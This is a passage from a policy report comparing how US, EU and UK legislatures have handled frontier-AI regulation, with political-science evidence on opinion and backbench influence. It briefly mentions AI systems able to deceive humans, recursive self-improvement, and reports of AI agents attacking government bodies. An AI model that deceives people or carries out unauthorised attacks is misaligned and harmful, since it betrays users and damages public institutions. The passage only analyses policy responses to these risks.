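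This bargain was hard to judge for someone who wants binding rules on frontier AI. Regular audits go further than anything in California's law. But states would have lost the power to act on problems the audits missed, and Congress might not have agreed on anything better before the three years ended.

As of late October, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law (Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*), and the White House was still trying to stop the states' laws. Developers must follow California's law unless a court blocks it.

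### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

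The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

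The department would have more power than any regulator that British parliamentarians have proposed. But it would be a cabinet department whose head the president would choose and could dismiss, so it would not be independent. An advisory board of experts would be independent but could only advise.

#### Would it ban today's AI?

Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence very broadly, including any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A model that was only as good as a competent lawyer, programmer and accountant might qualify. On the day they published the summary, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (Axios). The text they introduced three weeks later is narrower. It covers systems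 that beat humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

The narrower definition does not solve the problem, because the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen points out in the libertarian magazine Reason that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers, which is another of the listed traits. By their own account, the bill would therefore outlaw models that companies already sell.

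Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a capacity to deceive humans as another trait. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, so a strict reading could cover far more than frontier models.

The sponsors' summary says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, so developers might not have to destroy these models. Removal works when a developer can separate the capability from the rest. But a model that can write and test software can also help with AI research, and no one knows how to remove the second skill while keeping the first. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he may intend that, but the definition of the precursors is too loose to guarantee it.

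Sobel's bill in the Commons has a related weakness. It targets work that improves a dangerous capability, while the American bill targets any system that has one and so would affect more existing models.

#### Its chances

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Others who worry about superintelligence were less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". The day before the sponsors introduced the bill, Trump said at the United Nations that AI was a race that America was winning and had to keep winning.

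ABC News reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November the Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027, though *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Athena Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Trump can still veto bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him, so any federal law he dislikes will need many Republican votes.

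Casar seems to have accepted this. He told a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might win some Republicans over.

### Which American efforts were cross-party?

| Effort | Sponsors or supporters | Binding rules on frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote against the moratorium, July 2025 | Both parties, 99 to 1 | No, but it left states free to make them |
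| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Republican and Democratic senators | Yes |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | One Republican, one Democrat | Yes, in exchange for pre-emption |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, September 2026 | One Democrat, one Republican | No, voluntary guidelines |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | An independent and a Democrat | Yes |

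The Risk Evaluation Act is the most serious cross-party attempt at federal rules for frontier AI. Republican Josh Hawley introduced it with Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would make developers of advanced AI take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request (LegisTrack). A company that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the committee has not sent it on for a vote.

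The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require much less. It would have a federal standards body publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely (Common Dreams).

Having sponsors from both parties therefore doesn't guarantee that a bill will progress. None of these bills has become law, and the only cross-party success was a vote to block a proposal.

### How the European Parliament won duties on general-purpose models

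Europeans also want rules. In a 2024 EU-wide Eurobarometer survey, 84% said that AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. That statement is mild and covers only one use of AI. Pollsters also asked about it after negotiators had settled the AI Act, so the responses can't explain what the negotiators agreed.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the EU's national governments adopted a position that left most of the detail on general-purpose AI to later rules.

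In June 2023 the European Parliament went further, voting 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version of the AI Act that required developers of "foundation models" to assess and reduce risks, document their models and register them. Brando Benifei, a centre-left Italian, and Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal Romanian, led the work, and most of the large political groups supported it.

The two sides then had to agree on one text. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. Ministers feared that strict rules would hold back two promising developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting in protest.

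The European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament kept legal duties for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, but let companies use a code of practice to show that they comply. It also accepted exceptions to the ban it wanted on police use of live facial recognition.

Parliament could insist on binding rules because the governments needed its vote. Most of them wanted the Act for other reasons, such as a single set of rules across the EU's market. European elections were due in June 2024, so if the talks had failed, there might have been no AI law for years. France, Germany and Italy could have tried to block the final text, but that would have meant bringing down the whole Act to avoid a few of its articles.

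### What the Commission can enforce

Every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Sanders and Casar's bill uses the same threshold, but would stop the work instead of imposing safety duties.

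These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary
- order a developer to comply or to reduce a systemic risk
- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the company withdraw it
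- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line if they were on the market before August 2025.

Britain has none of these powers over frontier developers. They would fill several of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found, including the lack of access to models, of incident reports and of the power to restrict deployment. The powers are much less effective for a model that a company never sells in Europe.

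The EU does not have an independent regulator for frontier AI either. The AI Office, which regulates frontier AI, is part of the European Commission. The Commission is independent of any one national government, but it proposes laws and negotiates trade deals with the United States, so it may have political reasons to be lenient with an American company. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a dangerous model but cannot fine anyone.

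### What each legislature can do

| Legislature | Can members propose a law? | Can it block a law? | Can it pass a law without the executive's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | Yes, but bills without government support rarely get enough time | Yes, though a government with a Commons majority seldom loses | In principle, but very rarely |
| US Congress | Yes | Yes, either chamber can | Only with two-thirds of both chambers, if the president vetoes it |
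| European Parliament | No, only the Commission can in most areas | Yes | No, national governments must agree too |

The European Parliament has the least power of the three to start a law. A member in Sobel's position could not have introduced a bill. The Parliament has more influence once the Commission has proposed a law that the governments want. It can then ask for changes in return for its consent, and a government that refuses risks losing the rest of the law.

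Labour backbenchers have no such moment, because there is no government AI bill to hold up. They could threaten a different bill, such as the cyber bill, but few would vote against their own government's security law to get rules on superintelligence. They can still embarrass or persuade ministers. Peers have a little more leverage, because they can defeat the government and delay its bills.

Power in Congress is more spread out. Most laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a minority can usually block them, and a federal frontier law is hard to pass. The moratorium was in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, so its opponents could not rely on the 60-vote rule and had to win a vote to remove it. The power to block helps those who are content with the outcome if nothing passes. In the United States, that outcome is now state laws, which suits many supporters of regulation.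 In Brussels in 2023, it would have been no AI law, which most governments wanted to avoid. In Westminster, it is the continuation of the voluntary system.

### What so few cases can show

Public opinion on AI regulation is similar in Britain, the United States and Germany, but the laws differ. Public support alone therefore can't be enough to produce binding rules on frontier AI.

The record of the negotiations suggests that the European Parliament's veto made the difference, because the governments that resisted binding duties gave way in talks they could not finish without Parliament. But three cases are too few to separate the veto's effect from that of other differences. The EU was already considering a bill when ChatGPT made general-purpose AI famous. Most frontier developers are American, so strict European rules put fewer European jobs at risk. Congress also has strong blocking powers,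 yet it has passed no law on frontier AI.

California offers a slightly better comparison because public opinion and the legislature hardly changed between its two bills. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter frontier bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the milder disclosure law, which Anthropic had endorsed. So the content of the bill, and how much of the industry would accept it, probably mattered more than public opinion or the legislature.

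## Do public opinion and backbench pressure change government policy in general?

Public opinion and backbench pressure can both change policy, but not reliably. Governments tend to follow public opinion on issues voters care about and can more easily ignore it on others. Backbenchers rarely pass laws of their own, but they and the opposition change a good deal of what ministers propose, often without winning a vote.

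### The thermostatic model

Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, describe public opinion as working like a thermostat. When the government does less than people want, they ask for more, and as it does more, they ask for less.

The model has two equations. One describes the public:

Rₜ = P*ₜ − Pₜ

P* is the amount of policy people would like in year t, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they want. If R is negative, they want less. R can rise because people's ideal level has gone up or because the government has cut back.

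Pollsters rarely measure P*, since few people could name their ideal health budget. Instead, they ask whether the government spends too little or too much, which measures R. Researchers then estimate how R responds to policy, using other survey answers and economic conditions as proxies for P*. If the thermostatic model is right, R falls when P rises.

The other equation describes the government:

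ΔPₜ = r + g₁Rₜ₋₁ + g₂Gₜ₋₁ + mₜ

ΔP is the change in policy this year, R is what the public wanted last year, and G is the party in power last year. The constant r is the usual change in policy, and m covers everything else. If g₁ is positive, policy follows public opinion even when the same party stays in office. The coefficient g₂ measures the effect of a change of party, so it captures voters' influence through elections.

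In an invented example, people want the government to spend £100 million a year on flood defences, and it spends £80 million, so R is 20. Suppose that g₁ is 0.25 and nothing else affects spending. The next year, spending rises by £5 million (0.25 × 20) to £85 million, and R falls to 15. The year after, spending rises by £3.75 million, and R falls to 11.25. Then a wet winter raises the public's ideal to £120 million, so R rises to 31.25 and the next increase is about £7.8 million. If a new governing party wanted to cut £5 million whatever the public thought, the increase would be only about £2.8 million.

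#### Why salience matters

Few people notice what the government does on an issue of low salience. In the model, the effect of policy on R depends on the issue's salience and can disappear when salience is very low. The government could then double its spending on flood defences without changing the polls, so a minister would learn little from them.

Politicians also have less reason to respond, because few voters will punish them. In the flood example, a government with a g₁ of 0.25 would shrink a £20 million gap to under £5 million in five years. With a g₁ of 0.02, the gap would still be about £18 million. A large majority on a low-salience issue, such as AI in Britain, can therefore last for years without much effect on policy.

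#### How well does the model fit?

Wlezien and Soroka tested the model with surveys from 17 countries between 1985 and the mid-2000s. They scored opinion on public spending from −100, if everyone strongly favoured cuts, to +100, if everyone strongly opposed them. When a country scored ten points higher, its government's spending grew about 0.7 percentage points faster the following year, or 0.4 points after accounting for economic growth and debt.

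That is a modest effect, and it may not all be due to politicians listening. For example, a recession could make both voters and ministers want more spending on the unemployed, and the statistics would look the same. The sample is also small, with at most 36 observations in this part of the analysis.

The form of government seems to matter too. In earlier work, Wlezien and Soroka found that policy followed opinion more closely in the United States, where Congress can rewrite or reject what a president proposes, than in Britain or Canada. In the larger study, governments were less responsive where the executive dominated the legislature, but this result was clear only when the researchers also accounted for the number of parties, in an analysis limited to 28 observations from 13 countries.

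Voters adjusted their views to policy much more in centralised countries such as Britain than in federal ones, probably because they can more easily see who is responsible. Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) discusses how voters learn what government is doing. Soroka and Wlezien found that television and newspapers give a good idea of which way policy is moving, and that the public as a whole responds, not just its best-informed members.

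According to *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, the model works only for issues that divide the parties. When the parties agree, a change of government gives people no reason to expect a different policy, so opinion does not react. On a third group of issues, opinion follows slow changes in society's values. Most tests of the model use spending, which a government can raise or lower a little every year. Passing a new law or setting up a new public body is a bigger step, and a government can put it off indefinitely.

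### Do politicians know what voters want?

To follow public opinion, politicians have to know what it is. In 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested what happens when legislators are told what their constituents think. New Mexico's legislature was about to hold a special summer session on the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. The other legislators did not receive any results.

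The legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the information most likely caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between polls and budgets.

However, the experiment covered one session of one state legislature with only 112 members. New Mexico's legislators were unpaid and had little staff, so they probably knew less about local opinion than MPs do. They were also freer to act on it, since British parties usually tell their MPs how to vote.

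Some legislators may also have shared their results with colleagues in the other group, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. A 2014 reanalysis tried to correct for this and estimated an effect nearly twice as large, but Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, reported a coding error in his earlier work, so that estimate is not reliable.

Politicians often misjudge public opinion. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 American politicians what their constituents thought about nine issues. In both 2012 and 2014, politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. Good Authority, a political science website, reports from an earlier version of the research that conservative politicians overestimated this support by more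 than 20 percentage points on average. Campaigns and elections did not seem to correct the error.

A later study, described in the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, suggests a simpler explanation, which is that members of the elite tend to assume the public agrees with them. The study found less support for the idea of a general conservative bias. A minister who dislikes a proposed rule may therefore believe that most voters dislike it too. Good polling could change that minister's mind, but it would not persuade one who already knows what voters want and thinks they are wrong.

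### Whose opinion counts?

Governments may listen to some people more than others. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page compared the views of average citizens, economic elites and interest groups with what the US government did on 1,779 policy issues. They found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

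"Independent" influence here means a group's influence after taking the other groups' views into account. If rich and average Americans both want a tax cut and get one, the outcome doesn't show whose support mattered. The finding is therefore compatible with average citizens getting much of what they want.

Critics of the study focused on this point. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien looked at the same issues and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 issues that divided them, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. With so few issues, chance could explain a gap of that size. Peter Enns (2015) argued that the two groups also tend to want more of the same things, so a government that followed only the rich would often produce policies close to what the middle class wanted.

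Gilens and Page reply that citizens who get their way only when the rich agree with them are lucky rather than powerful. That is a fair point about democracy, but the critics are more convincing about outcomes. When two groups agree so often, it is hard for any statistical method to separate their influence. Another limitation is that the study covers only the United States, where campaigns depend much more on private money than they do in Britain.

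Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business wins when voters pay little attention. He studied French, German, Japanese and Dutch rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. These rules affect thousands of jobs, but few voters follow them. In his account, managers' organisations get the rules they want because politicians defer to their expertise and much of the work happens in committees that journalists rarely report on.

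According to Culpepper, business loses some of its advantage when the public starts paying attention, because politicians can then win votes by standing up to it. Executive pay, for example, angers many voters, so companies find it harder to keep politicians out of it.

The argument fits the thermostatic model well, since in both the public has more influence on salient issues. But salience doesn't guarantee that the public will win, because a company can still threaten to move jobs abroad during a heated public debate. Four countries are also a small sample for testing a general theory.

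### Changing a government's bill

The Commons rarely defeats a government that has a majority, which makes Parliament look weaker than it is. In *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, Russell, Gover and colleagues tracked all 4,361 amendments proposed to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012. Ministers proposed 886, and Parliament agreed to 95% of them. Of the 3,475 proposed by others, Parliament agreed to 125 but later reversed 99, leaving 26, or 0.7%.

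That figure is misleading because of the way ministers make concessions. Typically, a backbencher or opposition member proposes an amendment, the minister promises to think about it, and the member withdraws it. Some weeks later the minister proposes an amendment with much the same effect, and it passes. The change is then counted as a government success, and the member's original amendment as a failure.

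To find such cases, the researchers grouped amendments with similar effects and followed each idea through the whole life of a bill. They found 2,050 separate ideas, of which 476 contributed to a change in policy, and 294 of those 476 came from outside the government. About 16% of the ideas from outside government contributed to some change, much more than 0.7%.

Most of the ministers' own amendments, 69%, had little effect on policy. Of the rest, 60% followed pressure from other members of Parliament.

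Many failed amendments were also never meant to pass. An opposition member may propose deleting a clause just to make the minister explain what it is for. Others propose amendments to advertise their party's policy or embarrass the government. Counting these amendments as defeats makes Parliament seem less influential than it is.

The table shows how often ideas from different groups led to a change.

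| Who first proposed the idea | Ideas, 2005–10 | Led to a change | Ideas, 2010–12 | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | 102 | 99.0% | 84 | 96.4% |
| Opposition front benches | 820 | 9.6% | 368 | 18.5% |
| Government backbenchers | 80 | 12.5% | 106 | 33.0% |

Opposition parties had the most successes because they made so many proposals. Government backbenchers had a higher success rate, but in 2005–10 the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and one unusual bill affected the later figures.

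Cross-party support made more of a difference. In 2005–10, 20% of ideas with such support led to a change, compared with 7% of those backed by only one party. In 2010–12 the figures were 33% and 20%. This may be partly because sensible or cheap proposals attract support from several parties and would have succeeded anyway. But ministers also have reason to worry about these alliances, which can defeat the government in the Lords and then win over its MPs.

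Labour's manifesto, for example, had promised a voluntary identity card scheme, but the Blair government's bill included an element of compulsion. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats tried to remove the compulsion, some Labour backbenchers were unhappy too, and the government backed down.

The study covers only bills that ministers had chosen to introduce. Many of the concessions to backbenchers were small, such as extending a savings scheme to people who received carers' benefits. A concession that follows an amendment also isn't always a response to it, because ministers may already have planned the change.

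### Influence before a bill appears

Ministers often change a bill before Parliament sees it because they expect opposition. Since the late 1990s, government departments have had to write a plan for getting each bill through Parliament, including where they expect opposition and how they will deal with it. A former minister told Russell and colleagues that "you'd be barmy" not to listen to your own backbenchers. If a minister drops an unpopular clause because 50 of the party's MPs would vote against it, those MPs have changed the law, but their influence won't appear in any count of amendments, votes or defeats.

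This kind of influence sometimes produces new government plans, though it more often weakens existing ones. Russell and Gover (2017), in *Legislation at Westminster*, describe how Labour MPs pressed for a law that would make it easier to prosecute companies for deaths they caused. They used private members' bills and early day motions, which are short statements that MPs can sign but that Parliament rarely debates. A source close to Blair told the researchers that "TB didn't want corporate manslaughter legislation". His government passed it anyway, partly to keep its backbenchers happy.

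This is strong evidence that backbenchers can help get a reluctant government to pass a law. But the trade unions and much of the Labour Party also wanted the law, and Russell and Gover think it is impossible to separate the influence of pressure groups from that of Parliament.

LSE's *Book Review* (2017) notes that the effect of anticipated reactions is especially hard to assess. The theory could fit any outcome. If ministers make a concession in Parliament, that looks like influence, and if they don't, they may have already made it in private. Researchers need more specific evidence, such as a draft that changed after backbenchers complained or an official's account of why it changed. Russell and Gover carried out more than 100 interviews partly for this reason, although participants in a negotiation may exaggerate their own role or forget somebody else's.

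### Select committee recommendations

Governments accept a substantial share of the hundreds of recommendations that select committees make each year. *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, studied seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010 and found that governments accepted about 40% of their recommendations and carried out a similar proportion. Recommendations for small changes were more likely to succeed, but about a third of those for major changes also did. An earlier study of environmental policy by Hawes, which Caygill discusses, found that the government had accepted 60% of recommendations.

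These rates can exaggerate a committee's influence. Caygill points out that a government may accept a recommendation but never carry it out, and that governments are more likely to accept weak recommendations. A committee could therefore raise its success rate by asking for less. If it asks a department to "continue to monitor" a problem, the minister can agree without doing anything new. The minister may also accept a proposal that the department had already decided on.

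Acceptance rates can also understate committees' influence. A government may reject a recommendation and adopt it years later under a different name, and Hawes concluded that committees' influence can be slow and indirect. Officials may also avoid a bad decision because they imagine having to defend it. Benton and Russell, quoted by Russell and colleagues, found that ministers often asked themselves "how would this look if there was an inquiry into it?"

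Some select committee recommendations become law through amendments. Of the ideas that Russell and colleagues followed across the 12 bills, 47 included government amendments that they could trace to a select committee. Ministers acted without further prompting in 13 of these cases. In the other 34, someone outside the government also proposed an amendment, so the committee's report was usually not enough by itself.

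The smoking ban shows how a committee can achieve a major change when it has a government bill to work on. In 2005 the government proposed to ban smoking in public places, with some exceptions. The Commons Health Committee criticised the exceptions, and its members lobbied other MPs for a complete ban. The government gave its MPs a free vote, and the Commons voted overwhelmingly for the complete ban.

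### Private members' bills

Members introduced 2,516 private members' bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 of them, or about 4%, passed, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. About three-quarters of those that passed came from MPs who had won a place in the ballot, a lottery that gives 20 backbenchers priority in each session. Only five of the 110 were ten-minute-rule bills, and another five started in the Lords.

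The most important hurdle is getting a debate. Just over a quarter of the bills had a second reading debate scheduled, and Parliament ran out of time for many of those. But more than half of the bills that passed second reading and got a date for their committee stage became law. Supporters can stop opponents talking a bill out if 100 MPs vote to end the debate, but few MPs are at Westminster on Fridays. The government can also block a bill that needs new public spending, for example to set up a public body, because only ministers can propose the motion that authorises the money.

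Even 4% overstates what backbenchers can do by themselves, because some of the successful bills are "handout bills", which government departments write and give to an MP who has done well in the ballot. These let ministers pass minor measures they have no time for in their own programme. Most recent successes are narrow. Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026) lists four Commons bills that had become law in the current session by early January. They dealt with importing pets, dogs that attack livestock, the space industry's liabilities, and absent voting in Scotland and Wales.

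Backbenchers achieved much more in the 1960s, when private members' bills legalised abortion, decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales, and suspended the death penalty. Governments have since become more willing to hold free votes on such questions in government time.

But members often introduce bills mainly to draw attention to an issue, and a bill that fails can still lead to a law. The Conservative MP Christopher Chope blocked a bill against upskirting (secretly taking pictures under someone's clothes) in June 2018 and another on protecting girls from female genital mutilation in February 2019. Both bills count as failures in the statistics, but the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) notes that the government then adopted them to get them into law quickly.

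But these two bills were short and cheap, and ministers already agreed with their aims. Ministers had little to lose by taking the bills over, and could expect public anger if they didn't. The corporate manslaughter law is a better precedent for a bill that ministers oppose, and it took backbenchers years of pressure and the support of much of their own party.

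## Have they changed UK policy on AI?

Pressure from MPs and peers probably helped put frontier AI on Andy Burnham's agenda in September 2026, but there is little evidence that it shaped what his government did next. AI incidents and expert advice better explain the measures of October and November. The public had favoured regulation for years before ministers acted, so public opinion cannot explain the timing, though it may have made it easier for them to act.

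### Two years of events

The table starts in December 2024, when ControlAI first approached parliamentarians.

| Period | Polls | Parliament | AI incidents | Warnings from AI companies' staff | Government policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 to Mar 2025 | 74% would give AISI a regulator's powers (Jan) | ControlAI begins its campaign (Dec); Holmes reintroduces his bill (Mar) | – | – | AI growth plan (Jan) |
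| Apr to Dec 2025 | 89% call independent regulation important | Peers defeat ministers on AI and copyright (May, June); over 100 parliamentarians back ControlAI (Dec) | – | – | Data (Use and Access) Act (June); minister plays down a general AI bill (Dec) |
| Jan to Mar 2026 | 80% want laws to make AI safer | Lords debates on advanced AI (Jan); Sobel's shutdown amendment (Mar) | People use Grok to make sexualised images (Jan) | – | Ministers promise to bring all chatbots under online safety law (Feb) |
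| Apr to Aug 2026 | 38% see more risk than benefit in AI (June); 1% name AI or technology as the top issue (Aug) | ControlAI's statement reaches 125 signatures (May) | – | – | Plan for compulsory testing lapses when Starmer leaves office (July) |
| Sep 2026 | YouGov reports growing worry | Sobel's bill (8th); letter to Burnham (11th); human rights committee's report (14th) | Reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia and the US | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Burnham promises to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency |
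| Oct 2026 | Cost of living is still the commonest concern | Business committee starts its inquiry (13th) | Report of a similar attack in Canada | Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees testify to MPs (13th) | Narayan's statement (12th); new clause in the cyber bill |
| Nov to early Dec 2026 | – | Business committee's report (18th) | AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions | Heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind speak to Burnham (28th) | £500 million in the Budget; four principles and a cabinet committee (30th); still no frontier AI bill |

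Most of the events that might have influenced the government happened in the same three months, so their order is weak evidence of cause. It is more useful to compare what we would expect to see if each explanation were true.

### Which explanation fits?

If voters drove a policy change, we would expect it to follow a rise in public concern and to be something popular, such as compulsory safety tests. If parliamentarians drove it, we would expect it to resemble the proposals in their bills and letters. A change made in response to an incident should address that kind of incident, and one based on expert advice should address the experts' concerns, including ones few voters have heard of.

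Starmer's plan to make testing before release compulsory fits the first two explanations. The public wanted such tests, Labour had promised binding rules, and MPs were asking why voluntary testing had not stopped Grok. The plan lapsed when Burnham replaced Starmer in July, although voters and MPs had not changed their minds.

Commentators had expected this. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, noted that polls had found support for regulation as high as 89%, but still expected Burnham to keep the existing strategy of speeding up the use of AI in public services. Naughton (2026), in *The six principles of AI*, wrote that if Burnham had thought much about AI, he was "keeping it to himself". A new Prime Minister could drop the plan without visible consequences, which is the clearest evidence that public support and sympathetic MPs were not enough.

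In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe asked whether a policy of treating AI as "not a priority" would survive an "AI shock", and the policy lasted until September.

Breese reports that Burnham promised at Labour's autumn conference to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency and to develop a global code. Only weeks earlier, the letter from more than 70 parliamentarians had asked him to use the presidency to pursue an international agreement. This is the best evidence of parliamentary influence, because the request was specific, the timing fits and Burnham did part of what the letter asked.

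Burnham did only part of what the signatories asked. They wanted a ban on superintelligence, and Stan quotes their call for "a coalition of the willing" against a security threat. Burnham promised a code that would also capture AI's benefits. Any Prime Minister who wanted to act on AI would have noticed that Britain was about to chair the G20, and Coxon's resignation and the reports about AI agents gave Burnham other reasons to act.

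The October measures closely fit the incidents. When Narayan announced them, he warned that a major cyberattack on the UK like the recent breach of Australia's healthcare system was "likely, if not inevitable", according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Most of the measures dealt with that kind of attack.

The government's new clause in the cyber bill differs from the amendment Sobel proposed to the same bill in March, which suggests that Parliament was not the main influence. Sobel wanted an emergency power to shut down AI systems and data centres, whereas the government's clause is mainly about inspecting and testing them. His amendment may still have shown ministers that they could use this bill to regulate AI.

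Campaigners and pollsters had focused mostly on laws, so neither public opinion nor pressure from Parliament would have led anyone to expect the Budget's £500 million for testing and cyber defence. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions probably came too late to influence the Budget, which takes weeks to prepare. The earlier incidents and AISI's advice are better explanations, because the money goes to the kinds of work Narayan described in October.

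### What Burnham and Byrne said

Burnham gave his own explanation for the intervention on 30 November. In the transcript Byrne published, he said it came from talks with the leading AI companies, from AISI and from "conversations with other leaders". He did not list voters or backbenchers among its sources. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

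AISI's letter can't have been the original cause, because Burnham received it only the day before. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind a day earlier, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A government is unlikely to write four principles and set up a cabinet committee in a weekend. Burnham said comments from various quarters, while he prepared for the G20, had already pointed to a change in the government's position. The letter and the calls probably confirmed a decision that was well advanced.

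AISI's influence on Burnham's language is easier to see. He read out two passages of the letter, and his main warning was about recursive self-improvement, which hardly features in opinion polls. But he could have heard the same warning in Parliament, because Sobel's bill would restrict automated AI research and Byrne's question to him was partly about it.

Burnham also had reasons to emphasise experts and companies. By crediting scientists, he could appear to be following the evidence. Crediting backbenchers could have made him look as if he was giving in to them, and encouraged them to ask for more. Saying that the companies wanted intervention could also reassure investors and Washington that he was not attacking the industry. He may have exaggerated the companies' support, and he did not say which of them wanted what.

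Byrne told Burnham that the principles "echo" his committee's report, and introduced the transcript by saying that Burnham had "picked up" many of them. A committee chair naturally wants a report to look influential. The claim is also useful to Byrne because, if Burnham has accepted the committee's principles, Byrne can ask why he has not accepted the laws that go with them.

The similarities are weak evidence that Burnham borrowed from the report, because independent checks and incident reports are common proposals, and versions of them are already law in the EU. The evidence would be stronger if he had used an idea distinctive to the committee. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants protection for whistleblowers and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but his principles include neither. They also omit the human rights committee's proposed ban on software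 that infers people's emotions, which Rijo describes. The committee seems to have followed Burnham on the G20, as it asked for evidence on a global convention about two months after he made his promise.

The committee was reacting to events too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) explains that the inquiry followed a week of whistleblower testimony, resignations and extreme warnings. If the same events prompted both the committee and the Prime Minister, they would have reached similar ideas even if Burnham had not read the report.

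Parliament influenced where Burnham spoke, since he said it felt right to start the conversation in front of the Liaison Committee. But this doesn't show that MPs influenced what he said.

### Did ControlAI's campaign work?

In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author posted the fullest assessment of ControlAI's campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. They compared it with eight other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law (the Big Ask), the People's Pledge for a referendum on EU membership, and Zero Hour, which promotes the Climate and Nature Bill. For each campaign they recorded how many politicians signed up, how long it took, how many staff worked on it and how much it asked of signatories.

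They concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient. It recruited about 94 legislators a year, or 31 for each of its three parliamentary advisers. It was also the only campaign to start with none of the advantages they looked for, such as founders with political contacts, celebrity supporters or existing public feeling about the issue.

The comparison is less favourable to ControlAI when limited to MPs, whose votes matter most. The table uses the evaluation's figures, and the rates for MPs are new calculations from them.

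| Campaign | Legislators recruited per year | MPs recruited per year | Parliamentary staff | Legislators per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | 33 to 37 | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 |

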